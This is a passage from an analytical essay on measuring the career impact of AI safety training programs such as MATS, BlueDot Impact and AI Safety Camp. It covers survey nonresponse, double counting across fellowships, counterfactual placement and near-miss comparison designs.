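Of those who did, 78% were working on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or control (limiting the damage AI systems can do if they don't). The 78% is made up of 49% who had a job or internship and 29% who were doing alignment research independently.

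The rate for all alumni depends on the people who didn't answer:

$$R = r\,p + (1-r)\,q$$

Here *r* is the response rate, *p* is the placement rate among respondents and *q* is the placement rate among non-respondents. MATS's survey gives *r* and *p*, but *q* could be anything from zero to 100%. The table shows *R* under four assumptions.

| Non-respondents' chance of being in alignment work | All alignment work | Jobs and internships only |
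|---|---|---|
| Same as respondents | 78% | 49% |
| Half as high | 57% | 35% |
| A quarter as high | 46% | 29% |
| Zero | 36% | 22% |

Assuming that none of the non-respondents were doing alignment work is surely too pessimistic. Successful people might also not answer, for example because they are busy with a new job. The survey did reach people who were still looking for their place in the field, since 39% of respondents said job recommendations would help them. If every non-respondent had been doing alignment work, the true rate would have been 90%.

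Still, the bias probably favors the program. MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. If it wrote to all of its roughly 446 fellows, a little over a quarter replied. MATS warns that the respondents are heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound on the program's impact.

The second column of the table matters because "independent researcher" covers very different situations. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the AI safety company Apollo Research, did safety research on a personal grant before joining MATS. For people like him, independent work is a step toward something larger. But one respondent to the 2024 survey had been applying for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful to go back to. A program that counts all independent research as success doesn't distinguish between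 these situations.

Programs can avoid much of the problem by looking up where alumni work instead of asking them. MATS said in 2024 that it was separately researching each alumnus's employer, since this information is usually public.

### The published rates side by side

*Apply to MATS Summer 2026* gives MATS's newer headline figure, 80%, right after the total of 446 fellows. In another notice for the same program, MATS specifies that the 80% applies to alumni who graduated before 2025. That restriction is sensible because it gives people time to find jobs, but 80% of 446, or 357 people, isn't a valid count because the total includes later fellows.

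Other programs publish rates with even less detail. BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, says that 25% of its graduates find impactful roles within six months. LASR Labs, a research program in London, tells applicants that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. In an appeal for donations, the Talos Network, which prepares people for careers in European AI policy, counts 58 of its 83 alumni as successes.

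| Program | Rate | Alumni counted | What counts | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | 78% | 72 respondents out of about 157 | Alignment or control work, including independent research | Early to mid-2024 |
| MATS, spring 2024 extension | 61% | A group of 36 | Full-time work on AI safety | Within five months |
| MATS, recruitment notice | 80% | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | Working directly in AI safety or security | Roughly a year or more after the program |
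| GovAI | About 60% | Fellowship alumni, number not given | Longer-term role in AI governance | After a year |
| BlueDot Impact | 25% | Graduates, number not given | "Impactful" roles, not defined | Within six months |
| LASR Labs | 90% | Alumni, number not given | Having gone on to work in AI safety or security | Not given |
| Talos | 70% | 83 alumni | Not defined in the headline figure | Not given |

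Readers can't use these rates to rank the programs. GovAI's 60% might well exceed MATS's 80% under a shared definition, since GovAI leaves out technical safety work and temporary posts. LASR's wording also seems to include anyone who has worked in the field at any point since the program. If so, its figure would count alumni who took a safety job and left the field after six months, while MATS's figure covers only people working in the field now.

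Of the four programs, Talos explains the least about what it counts, but only Talos and MATS give both a numerator and a denominator. Talos's figure, 58 of 83 alumni, is easier to check because anyone with a list of the alumni could try to find the 58.

The rates are also a poor measure of scale. A course with 1,000 graduates and a 25% placement rate has 250 people in the jobs it counts, while a program with 16 graduates and a 90% rate has about 14. The smaller program can choose applicants who were already close to getting a job in the field. A funder who rewarded high rates would encourage every program to do the same.

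### One person on several lists

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay tried to count alumni across the whole field by going through 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and IAPS. The profiles must date from after the summer of 2023, because 218 of them come from MATS, which had only about 157 alumni at that time.

Clay estimated that around 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety. The estimate is rough because Clay extracted some of the data with AI tools and judged by eye, without a formal definition, whether each person worked in the field. The sample is limited to people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who has changed careers has less reason to mention it. The sample also includes people who were still in a fellowship at the time.

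Several readers were surprised that the figure was so high. Clay replied that MATS had found a similar rate among its own alumni. That is only modest support, since MATS accounts for a third of the profiles.

The overlap between programs is a more useful finding. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, and 72 (11.1%) had done one afterward. Clay found the second figure surprising, since these fellowships are supposed to lead straight into jobs, and thought doing another one was inefficient. One commenter was less worried, arguing that some people need three months of support to change careers and others need six.

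Among ERA's alumni, 20.2% went on to another fellowship, compared with 6.9% at MATS. Clay found 13 people who had moved between ERA and GovAI, nine between GovAI and IAPS, and seven between GovAI and Talos. Each of them is an alumnus of two programs, and both programs can count those who now work in AI governance.

Adding up placements from different fellowships can count the same person twice. Suppose two fellowships have 20 alumni each and each reports placing 12, for a total of 24 placements. If six of the people placed attended both fellowships, only 18 different people found jobs.

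The combined rate is also wrong. Dividing 24 placements by 40 alumni gives 60%, but the 40 alumni are only 34 different people, 18 of whom were placed, which is 53%. The overlap raises the rate because people who stay in the field have more chances to attend another program, so they can be counted two or three times among the successes.

Other organizations can claim credit for a person's career alongside fellowships. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving describes how several people came to work on AI safety. One is Catherine Brewer, who found the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours before university, joined Oxford's effective altruism group, and did the ERA fellowship and then the GovAI fellowship. Brewer now works on AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving. At least four organizations could count the same person in the same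 job among their results.

Bergal also reports a 2023 survey in which her team asked 329 people to name the four things that had most influenced their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. University groups were named by 25% of respondents, 80,000 Hours by 20%, and effective altruism conferences by 12%. Like placement counts, these figures can overlap. Each respondent gave four answers, so the percentages could add up to 400%.

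### Dividing a career among its influences

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had already tried to address overlapping credit in 2020. That autumn it surveyed about 200 people by invitation, most of whom worked on or were interested in protecting humanity's long-term future. Respondents described what had influenced their careers, and the funder's staff, rather than the respondents, calculated the shares of credit in several ways.

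In one method, Open Philanthropy asked respondents an open question about what had increased the good they expected to do, then had them pick the four most important factors. It collected 867 answers and calculated what share went to each organization, person or piece of writing. When two organizations had run a program together, staff usually gave each half the credit. They also split credit for career coaching between 80,000 Hours and the individual coach.

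In the other main method, respondents rated 34 organizations, works and discussion forums. An influence gained one point for helping slightly, three for helping and ten for helping a lot, and lost the same amounts for harm. Respondents could use each of the most extreme ratings only three times. Open Philanthropy then divided each influence's points by the total. No influence got more than 10% of the total, and the highest scores were about 40 times the lowest.

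Both methods prevent double counting, because shares of a fixed total can't add up to more than 100%. But the result depends on what the total includes. When respondents could name anything, about 62% of their answers fell outside the named people, organizations, works and forums that staff tracked. These included general mentions of the effective altruism community and things like a supportive family or an open mind. The second method leaves out most such causes, so nearly all the credit goes to the organizations on the list.

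The wording of the question also changed the results a great deal. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents saw its name on a list, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences themselves. Respondents knew that Open Philanthropy was asking, and some may have been crediting it for its grants to other organizations on the list. In a sample of 50 respondents, about 20% contradicted themselves by naming one organization, work or forum among their top factors and then preferring a different one when choosing from the list.

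Open Philanthropy recommended weighting the different measures about equally and treating them all with some suspicion. For placement claims, it would be simpler and still help a lot if a program reported how many of its placed alumni had also attended another program and named those programs, as Clay's data partly does.

Open Philanthropy's staff also weighted each respondent by their own uncertain guess at how much good that person's career would do. OpenAI scored much better with these weights than without them, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. The staff evidently thought in 2020 that a job at a leading AI company could be very valuable, though many people in the field would disagree.

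### Whether a job at an AI company is a success

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models. Some of their researchers work on making those models safer, and others work on making them more powerful (*capabilities* work). Placement figures often don't show how many alumni do each kind of work.

MATS's 2024 survey has a category for capabilities work but none for jobs at AI companies. Fellows on safety teams at these companies generally chose "alignment/control", so most are counted in the 49% for that category. The corrected figure for capabilities work is 1.4%, or one person out of 72. MATS first published 7%, which counted five people, but two of them had not completed the program in the period covered and two others had answered too late. Including the two late answers would give 4.1%, but MATS argued that this would be misleading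 because it had left out other late answers too.

The correction is reasonable, and MATS still published how all three eligible people described their work: "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", "Pretraining team at Anthropic", and work on safety-related startups at a business incubator. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a model, and improving it usually makes the model more capable. The third job sounds more like safety work, although the person chose the other label.

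Other counts are higher. Clay estimated that 4.5% of the people in the nine-fellowship dataset, around 30, worked at frontier companies outside explicit safety teams. A commenter from MATS on Bergal's essay put the ratio of safety to capabilities jobs among MATS alumni at 8 to 1. If 80% of alumni work in safety, that ratio means about 10% work on capabilities, far more than in the 2024 survey.

MATS's analysis of its 2025 survey has one column for frontier companies, with rates from 50% to 100% depending on the group, and another for AI safety organizations, with rates from 83% to 100%. Many respondents must appear in both. The analysis's summary puts the share at safety organizations at 50% to 80% or more, so the columns can't be a simple count of where people now work.

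People who see these jobs as successes say a safety researcher can do more good close to the most advanced models. One MATS alumnus who was about to join Anthropic expected the work there to inform the company's safety policies and, through governance, those of others. On this view, a placement on a company's safety team may be among the best results a program can achieve.

Critics worry that training programs supply AI companies with talent. In 2023 MATS listed this among the criticisms of efforts to grow the field, and called the concerns real and important. The worry doesn't go away entirely when alumni join safety teams. A commenter under Bergal's essay argued that techniques that keep today's models well behaved can speed up progress and still fail on much more capable systems. If so, a safety researcher could help a company sell a better product and move on to the next model sooner.

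Another commenter answered with hypothetical numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a program adds 500 people to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1, because 500 people increase the smaller group by a much larger proportion.

Whether that is an improvement depends on what makes AI dangerous. If safety research mainly has to keep up with capabilities research, a better ratio helps. If the main problem is too little time before dangerous systems arrive, the extra 500 capabilities researchers make things worse, and the better ratio may not make up for it.

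The same reasoning applies to MATS's ratio of 8 to 1. If each safety researcher does one unit of good, the program does more good than harm unless the average capabilities researcher does more than eight units of harm. The MATS commenter thought that adding 100 capabilities researchers for each new safety researcher would roughly break even, but also considered 10 reasonable. By either estimate, the good done by MATS's safety researchers would far outweigh the harm done by its capabilities researchers.

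However, an average can hide a few people with enormous effects. One critic in the same discussion argued that earlier efforts to get people to worry about catastrophic risks led, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those efforts are to blame for three leading AI companies, they may have done more harm than good, even if nearly everyone else they influenced went into safety.

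Bergal replied that anyone who blames the movement for the companies should also credit it for the wider effort to prevent catastrophes, and that without the movement the world would face the same dangers with less preparation. She added that AI now attracts so much other money and talent that training programs can no longer speed it up much. That seems right for an ordinary graduate who joins a large company today, but it is less reassuring about the rare graduate who starts a new one. A placement rate would count that founder as a success if the company called itself a safety company.

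## Whether a program changed its alumni's careers

A founder whom a training program counts as a success might have started the same company without it. Many of the alumni counted in a placement rate might also have found the same jobs without the program, since people who apply for a research fellowship usually already want to do that kind of research. Counting placements more carefully won't show whether the program changed their careers, because a placement rate measures only what alumni went on to do.

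### Two conditions for adding someone to the field

A placement adds to the field if the person would not have got the job without the program and the job would not otherwise have gone to someone as good. The second condition concerns *replaceability*, the extent to which another person would have done the work about as well.

Suppose a year's work in an AI safety job is worth 100 units. A physics teacher who has never thought about AI safety takes a course, then fills a post that had been empty for a year because nobody suitable applied. Because she would not have applied without the course and the post would otherwise have stayed empty, the gain is close to 100 units a year, minus whatever good she would have done as a teacher.

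Suppose a fellowship admits a doctoral student in machine learning who has already published on AI safety and has two job interviews lined up. Without the fellowship, he would have found a similar job six months later, so the field receives a one-time gain of half a year of his work, or 50 units. If he turned down an immediate offer to do the fellowship, the field may have lost a few months of his work.

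In a third case, a career changer who needed the program wins a job with 200 applicants. The runner-up would have produced 97 units a year, so the employer gains only 3. The effect on the field then depends on where the runner-up goes. The field gains a worker if she takes another safety job that would have stayed empty, but if she goes to work for a bank, the program has only changed who works in the field.

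Alumni who start organizations are harder to fit into this scheme because they create jobs instead of competing for them. But they compete for grants, and a funder that supports one new group may turn down another.

How common each case is depends on what the field is short of. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that the main shortage is of senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. Employers have become extremely selective in response, and AI tools are raising the standard further by taking over simpler work. An alumnus who meets that standard adds a worker to the field if employers would otherwise leave the post empty, but mostly displaces another candidate if the number of junior posts depends on how many supervisors there are.

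### What alumni say would have happened

The easiest way to study what alumni would have done without a program is to ask them. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Only 68% of the 72 respondents had published anything on alignment during or since MATS, so the 78% is presumably a share of those 49 people, or about 38. The share of respondents working on alignment or control was also 78%, by coincidence.

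MATS's summary combines the answers "possibly" and "probably", so a reader can't tell whether the program was necessary for few of the publications or most of them. Suppose "possibly" means a 20% chance that the publication depended on MATS and "probably" means 75%. MATS would then have been necessary for about 16% of the publications if all 38 people chose "possibly", and about 59% if they all chose "probably". The publications also varied a great deal, and the most common type was a post on the forum LessWrong.

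Among alumni, 10% reported that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. One founder wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. The respondent who reported founding Timaeus, a research group, thought that something like its agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. The second answer gives MATS less credit but is more useful, because it separates whether the work would have happened from when.

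The survey also found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month for fellows in the summer of 2023. This is evidence of strong motivation, but not much evidence of whether the program changed their careers. Many of those willing to work unpaid may have been determined enough to enter the field anyway. Others may have had no other way to reach a good mentor, in which case the program mattered a great deal to them.

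Self-reports are even less useful for judging whether someone just as good would otherwise have filled the job. When MATS asked alumni in its 2025 survey how the program had helped them, the most common answers were better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). Better skills make someone more useful in whatever job they get. But a better résumé or reference may only move them ahead of an equally able candidate, and alumni can't know who would have been hired instead.

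80,000 Hours has the longest record of trying to turn such answers into a measure of impact. Its basic unit was the "significant plan change". *New definition of a significant plan change* counted one when someone told 80,000 Hours that it had caused them to change their intended career path in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. The definition relied on the person's own view of their plan, what had changed it and whether the change was beneficial.

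Staff then scored each change 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 by how much extra good they expected from it. They reduced the score for the chance that the person would have changed plans anyway, and again for the chance that the person would have reached an equally good job later. Together these reductions could range from 20% or less to 80% or more. By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had recorded 1,986 changes worth 1 point, 133 worth 10 points, 20 worth 100 points and one worth 1,000 points. It estimated the total at about 6,000 points after downgrades, and that each 100 points had taken $45,000 and a little under half a year of staff time.

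About half of those points came from the top 21 people, so the method's accuracy depended heavily on the judgments about them. One was a Harvard law student who had been considering corporate, environmental or prison law. An adviser suggested AI policy and made introductions, which led to an internship and then a job offer from the research center that later became GovAI. The student and 80,000 Hours both thought this path would have been quite unlikely without the advice. Another, a lawyer who moved into AI policy, estimated that he started directly useful work two years sooner than he would have without 80,000 Hours.

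Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, later asked some of the people whose career changes had scored highest more detailed questions about what would have happened otherwise. Some described a much smaller role for 80,000 Hours than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that 80,000 Hours' impact on the changes it tracked was half what the 2018 review had claimed. When 80,000 Hours reviewed its own cases, five that had scored 100 or more no longer met the standard. In *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours calls this the most important mistake it discovered in 2019 and admits it was too credulous about how easy it is to change someone's career, especially if that person is already connected to effective altruism.

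This is the best evidence available on how far to trust alumni who credit a program. Respondents can honestly give a program too much credit, because being asked what it did for them makes them think about the program. They remember other causes when they are also asked what else they were considering and who else was advising them. One case doesn't justify halving every program's self-reported impact, but a program that has asked only about its own effect should expect its figure to fall once it asks about other influences.

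80,000 Hours spent about one full-time staff year building two replacement systems. One examines the most valuable career changes in depth. The other counts people who took a different job or degree and had at least a 30% chance of not doing so without 80,000 Hours. In its 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said the organization had increased their impact, 266 met this test, and staff judged 19 to be the most impressive cases. The person who used to run the in-depth system says that it takes hundreds of hours, its results arrive years late, and different raters often disagree.

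### Before and after a course

A program can also compare what participants did before and after it. BlueDot Impact did this for an online course on AI alignment that two of its staff had run in 2022 while working for an effective altruism group in Cambridge. The course received 450 applications, offered 342 places and cost £440 per student. Staff read each person's application to judge whether they already worked on AI safety. About two years later, they searched for everyone online and sent a survey.

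At the start, 18 of the 342 were working on AI safety. By early 2024, BlueDot Impact counted 123 who were doing so roughly full-time, an increase of 105. This method is better than a survey alone because it includes people who don't respond and takes its baseline from documents written before the course. But during those two years, ChatGPT came out in November 2022, public interest in AI rose sharply, and new safety jobs appeared, so some of the 105 would have entered the field without the course.

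BlueDot therefore divided the 105 by what they had written in their applications. Eighty-five had already wanted a career in AI safety, and BlueDot says only that it accelerated them or made them more effective. The other 20 had expressed no such interest. BlueDot concludes that these 20 would not be in the field without the course, although earlier in the same analysis it says this only of "most of" them.

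| What the course gets credit for | People | Course cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone working on AI safety in 2024 | 123 | £1,220 |
| Everyone who entered the field after the course began | 105 | £1,430 |
| Those with no earlier interest in such a career | 20 | £7,520 |

The cost per person rises sixfold from the first row to the last, though the facts are the same. Even the last row may credit the course with too many people, since someone with no interest in AI safety in January 2022 could have become interested when everybody else did. It may also credit the course with too few, since many people announce a career plan and never follow it, and the course may have been decisive for some of the 85. Data on the 108 unsuccessful applicants could have helped. If a fifth of them had also entered the field by 2024, for instance, that would have suggested how much of the increase to expect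 without the course, though they were probably weaker candidates on average.

Holton and Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research applied a stricter test to AI Safety Camp, a part-time program that forms teams around a research project. They looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all of which ran online. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but published something afterward, not counting work from their camp project. They then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, who might well have published anyway. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers had plausibly changed direction.

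Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from every camp and got 24 replies, about a tenth of the total. Four respondents (16.7%) thought the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research, and eight more said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camp was pivotal for none of the non-respondents, the rate is four out of 249, or 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin trusted the tracking more than the survey and estimated, with 70% confidence, that the true rate was 5–10%.

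The cost estimate follows from this. The organizers proposed to spend between $60,000 and $300,000 a year on about 100 participants:

- $60,000 for ten new researchers is $6,000 each.
- $60,000 for five is $12,000 each.
- $300,000 for ten is $30,000 each.
- $300,000 for five is $60,000 each.

The published headline range of $12,000–30,000 uses only the two middle figures. The highest figure is ten times the lowest, even before allowing for the chance that the conversion rate lies outside 5–10%. The published range also covers only the camp's own spending. At least one participant went from the camp to MATS and then to a research grant, so the full cost of producing that researcher includes all three.

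Holton and Yagudin say the main weakness of their assessment is that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so even the eight may not have needed it. The organizers paid $10,000 for the assessment, and Holton and Yagudin disclose that Arb's directors were alumni of the camp. Still, the result doesn't look skewed in the organizers' favor, because they could have advertised the 21 people, or the many jobs their alumni hold, and the assessment reduced that claim to eight people.

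ML4Good, which runs short AI safety training programs, published an assessment in 2026 that it had previously used only in a funding application. It reported the response rate for its alumni survey, tried to estimate results for alumni who didn't reply, and included all its costs in its cost per outcome. It also chose its measures of success before sending the survey, so it couldn't pick whichever result looked best. It had no comparison group, but said it would aim to include one for its next cohort. Without one, estimating results for alumni who didn't reply gives a better picture of what happened to alumni, but doesn't show what would have happened to them without the program.

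### What employers can add

Only employers know who else they could have hired. 80,000 Hours comes closest to asking them, through a headhunting service that sends hiring managers lists of suitable people. 80,000 Hours (2025) reported 491 searches since 2023 and counted 24 placements in which the search made some difference, a rate of about 5%. It described 15 cases from the first part of 2025 in more detail. In each, the employer hired someone who had not applied by another route and whom it was not otherwise considering.

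If an employer had never heard of a candidate, that is good evidence that it would not have hired that person without 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours also says the roles would probably not have been filled otherwise, but this doesn't follow, because the employer may have had another candidate. In a 2026 job advertisement, 80,000 Hours says that roughly half the people eventually hired for the roles it searches for were never in its database, so these employers often find someone elsewhere. A recruit may also have left another safety job to take the new one.

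80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* reports a survey of 91 organizations that identified about 181 new placements through its job board. At the 45 organizations that gave usable answers, about 20.8% of the top candidates came from the board. Even if none of those candidates would have heard of the jobs without it, employers would still have had nearly four fifths of their top candidates. That sounds like a modest loss for a typical vacancy, although the average could hide a few specialist posts with only one good applicant.

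A training program could collect better evidence by asking each employer, when it hires one of the program's alumni, what it would have done if that person had not applied. In the week of the decision, the hiring manager can easily say whether they would have been just as happy with the next candidate or would have closed the search. A year later, they will have forgotten the runner-up and may not want to tell the program that its graduate was replaceable.

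### Comparing applicants on either side of the admission line

Evaluators can study whether alumni would have entered the field anyway by comparing people who were barely admitted with *near-miss applicants*, who scored just below the admission line. Comparing all alumni with all rejected applicants would be unfair, because the program chose the stronger candidates. If the last person admitted scored 70.1 and the first person rejected scored 69.9, the difference between them is mostly luck, and any large difference in their later careers probably comes from the program.

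Noisy scoring of applicants makes it easier to tell whether a program changed its alumni's careers. LawrenceC, who writes about AI safety, collected one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers at two different times. On average the ratings hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who did best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". Ratings this unstable can still separate strong applicants from hopeless ones, but they are little help in deciding who belongs just above or just below a cutoff.

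The simplest study compares, say, the 30 lowest-scoring people admitted with the 30 highest-scoring people rejected. A *regression discontinuity design* improves on it by allowing for the fact that higher scorers tend to do better anyway. It works like this:

1. Choose the outcome before seeing any results. Full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision would be a reasonable choice.
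2. Take the scores of everybody who applied in a given round and mark the admission line.
3. Find out what each person is doing, using the same public sources for those admitted and those rejected.
4. Plot the outcome against the score. Fit one line to the people just below the admission line and another to those just above it.
5. Extend both fitted lines until they reach the admission line. The gap between them is the estimated effect of admission.

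In symbols, if *Y* is 1 for someone in safety work and 0 for anyone else, *s* is the score and *c* is the admission line, the effect is

$$\tau=\lim_{s\downarrow c}E[Y\mid s]-\lim_{s\uparrow c}E[Y\mid s]$$

The first term is the share of narrowly admitted applicants who work in AI safety, and the second is the same share for narrowly rejected applicants.

Suppose 75% of the applicants a program admits end up in safety work, compared with 20% of those it rejects. If the two fitted lines reach the admission cutoff at 60% and 45%, the program's effect there is 15 percentage points. Most of the 55-point gap then reflects whom the program selected, and claiming the whole gap as the program's effect would overstate it.

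Economists and sociologists have used the design on similar programs. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) applied it to early-career research grants and found that people who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much research funding over the next eight years as people who narrowly missed one.

The method requires that nothing except admission changes at the cutoff, and that staff can't move favored applicants above it. Admissions can be messier in practice, as they were for MATS's summer 2026 program, which drew about 2,200 applicants. Those applying for empirical research received a composite score based 50% on research skill, 35% on technical ability and 15% on soft skills. About 600 people advanced to a stage in which individual mentors ranked those who had applied to them, and MATS made about 120 offers. Someone who scored just above the cutoff was therefore considered by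 a mentor but not guaranteed an offer.

Some applicants below the cutoff also got that chance. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes 14 people in one special group who failed the scoring stage. Mentors still ranked eight of them. MATS moved another 133 people forward through recommendations for particular mentors.

A researcher can correct for this by dividing the jump in the outcome by the jump in the chance of taking part. If crossing the score line raises someone's chance of joining MATS by 10 percentage points and their chance of later working in safety by 2, the estimated effect of joining is 2/10, or 20 points. This requires a far larger sample, because a jump of 2 points is much harder to detect than one of 20. It would probably be better to compare the last person offered a place on each mentor's ranked list with the first person who wasn't. Those lists also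 help with the older cohorts, since MATS didn't review applications centrally until 2026.

### How many applicants a study would need

Even with a clean cutoff, a study needs many applicants. The table shows how many it needs on each side of the cutoff to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, assuming that 60% of people just above the cutoff end up in safety work.

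| Share in safety work without the program | Effect of the program | Simple near-miss comparison | Regression discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 points | 40 on each side | 160 on each side |
| 40% | 20 points | 95 on each side | 380 on each side |
| 50% | 10 points | 385 on each side | 1,540 on each side |

Each number in the last column is four times the one before it, assuming that scores are spread evenly near the cutoff and the fitted lines are straight. The study needs the extra people because it has to estimate where each fitted line ends, and the ends are estimated least precisely.

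MATS now takes around 120 fellows at a time. If a quarter of them are close enough to the admissions cutoff to be useful, the simple comparison would need four cohorts to detect an effect of 20 points, and the full design would need 13. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time, and the training program ARENA about 30, so neither could do this alone within a reasonable period. Several programs could pool their applicants, but the result would describe the average program and might hide that one works and another doesn't.

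A small study can still be worth doing if it reports the uncertainty. With 30 people in each group and a measured difference of 20 percentage points, the plausible range runs from about –5 to 45. That would rule out the program accounting for nearly all its alumni's careers, as some readers infer from an 80% placement rate. The lack of a statistically significant result would not show that the program has no effect.

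The answer applies only to applicants near the admissions cutoff, where similar people are both accepted and rejected. A program admits nearly all of its very best applicants, so there are too few equally good rejected applicants to compare them with. Results near the cutoff suit a funder deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but a funder deciding whether the program should exist also needs to know how it affects applicants well above the cutoff.

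A further problem is that many rejected applicants will join another fellowship, as more than a fifth of the alumni in Clay's data had done. The study then measures this program's advantage over the next one available, so a small difference could mean that both programs are excellent.

The other problem is replaceability. If an admitted fellow and a near-miss applicant compete for the same job, and the fellow gets it because of the program's name on a résumé, the study records one success above the admission cutoff and one failure below it. That looks like a large effect, but the field still has one worker in one job. The grant study has the same problem, since some of the money that went to narrow winners might otherwise have gone to narrow losers. A discontinuity design can show that a program changed who got ahead, but only employers can say whether the field gained anything.

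### Acceleration, screening and exceptional alumni

Commenting on Holton and Yagudin's assessment, Ryan Kidd of MATS objected to judging programs by how many people they convert to AI safety. MATS believes that much of its impact comes from helping people who might have entered the field anyway become competent researchers much sooner. Kidd argued that most applicants already know the subject and should be compared with junior researchers who apply for their own funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. He has also argued that the strongest applicants would take a better option, such as a permanent job, if they had one.

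When people give up well-paid work to join MATS, their choice is reasonable evidence that they expect to benefit from it. But they could benefit a lot while the field gains only a little, for instance if the program makes a career they were likely to have anyway more pleasant or prestigious.

A comparison group is no less useful when a program speeds up careers. How long someone takes to get a first safety job is easier to study than whether they ever get one, because every applicant who finds a job provides a date. If fellows take a median of eight months and near-miss applicants take fourteen, the program has saved about six months. The same method would also test the estimates of the 10% of alumni who thought MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months.

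The value of starting six months earlier depends partly on how soon very powerful AI arrives. If safety work only matters for the next three years, starting a year earlier turns two useful years into three, an increase of 50%. Over a 30-year career, the same head start adds about 3%. People who start earlier may also have less to offer, because they miss out on skills they would have gained in the meantime. 80,000 Hours overlooked this when it first scored speed-ups. One MATS alumnus thought that staying in a machine learning job would have made them a better engineer.

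Defenders of training programs also point out that admission is a signal. A small organization with no recruiting staff can save weeks by starting with people whom a selective fellowship has already chosen, so a program may help employers even if it only selects participants and doesn't change them. This seems right, and a program could estimate this value by asking hiring managers how much time and money they would have spent finding the same person. But if screening is the main benefit, a good entrance test might provide most of it without months of stipends and mentoring. Claiming to save employers effort is also different from claiming to have created researchers.

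A harder objection is that a few people may account for most of a program's value. A commenter from ML4Good very roughly estimated that the best three participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. The program runs mainly for those three, and a study of people near the admission cutoff would not include them.

Outstanding people are the most likely to succeed without help, so a program may make its largest difference through borderline fellows. That depends on how much the program changes each fellow's chances and how much their work is worth. Suppose a cohort has 60 fellows, and one of them will do work worth 100 times an ordinary fellow's. She had a 90% chance of doing it without the program, so the program's expected contribution through her is 10% of 100, or the work of 10 ordinary fellows. If the program raises each of the other 59 fellows' chances of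 a safety career by 20 percentage points, it contributes the work of about 12 ordinary fellows through them. The exceptional fellow therefore accounts for nearly half the program's value, even though she would probably have done the work without it.

The objection still holds, but it doesn't justify relying on the placement rate, which gives that fellow the same weight as everyone else. A program that believes its value lies in a few people should investigate those few closely, as 80,000 Hours learned to do. It can start with founders' own statements, such as the one about Apollo Research, but it should also ask those people about their other options and contact the employers, mentors and funders who knew them at the time.

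### Randomizing places

The most reliable way to measure a program's effect on careers would be a lottery. The program could identify twice as many good applicants as it has places, admit half of them at random and follow both groups for a few years. Admission would be the only systematic difference between the groups across the whole range of applicant scores, not just near the admission cutoff.

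Kidd gave several reasons why MATS shouldn't admit fellows by lottery. Its mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and they are scarcer than good fellows. MATS can't make them accept someone they didn't pick, and might lose them if it tried. A weaker group of fellows would waste the time of the field's best researchers when Kidd expects AI with general human abilities within a few years. MATS's most valuable results, such as new organizations and influential research, take another 6 to 18 months to appear, so the lottery's results might come too late to be useful. Others worried that a lottery would be unfair to an outstanding applicant who lost at a critical point in their career.

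The harm to mentors is a serious objection to drawing lots among all good applicants, but less so to a lottery confined to people whom a mentor considers about equal. If a mentor can't decide between the fourth and fifth names on a list, the mentor loses very little on average by tossing a coin. A program could announce the rule before anyone applies, and give the lottery's losers a certificate confirming that they had been selected, which would preserve some of selection's value as a signal. Too few people might qualify in any one round, so this lottery too would probably have to run across several programs.

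A retrospective study uses applications that programs have already judged, so no mentor has to take an unwanted fellow and no cohort is made weaker. If time is short, that is another reason to prefer this kind of study, because people who applied two years ago already have careers to look up. The cutoff for admission needn't be arbitrary, as long as the applicants just above and just below it are alike, so the comparison can also be made for programs that admit everyone above a fixed standard instead of filling a set number of places.

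A study of past applicants leaves staff room to choose a flattering result. They could try several definitions of "safety work" and several distances from the admission cutoff, and publish only if they liked the answer. To prevent this, they could publicly post the outcome measure and analysis plan before opening the data, and have someone who doesn't know which applicants got in classify the careers. They would also need a legal basis for using the scores, such as new consent, since applicants did not agree to have their careers studied. For future rounds, a consent checkbox on the application form would be enough.

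## Policy documents that repeat an organization's ideas

A think tank that advised a government on its AI strategy can usually point to a recommendation, a later document that resembles it, and perhaps some record of contact with the officials involved. A training program can compare the applicants it narrowly admitted with those it narrowly rejected, but the think tank has no similar comparison because the government wrote only one strategy.

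An organization has *idea influence* on a document if its work was one of the causes of the document's content. Similarity between the document and the organization's work is evidence of influence, but officials may already have agreed with the organization.

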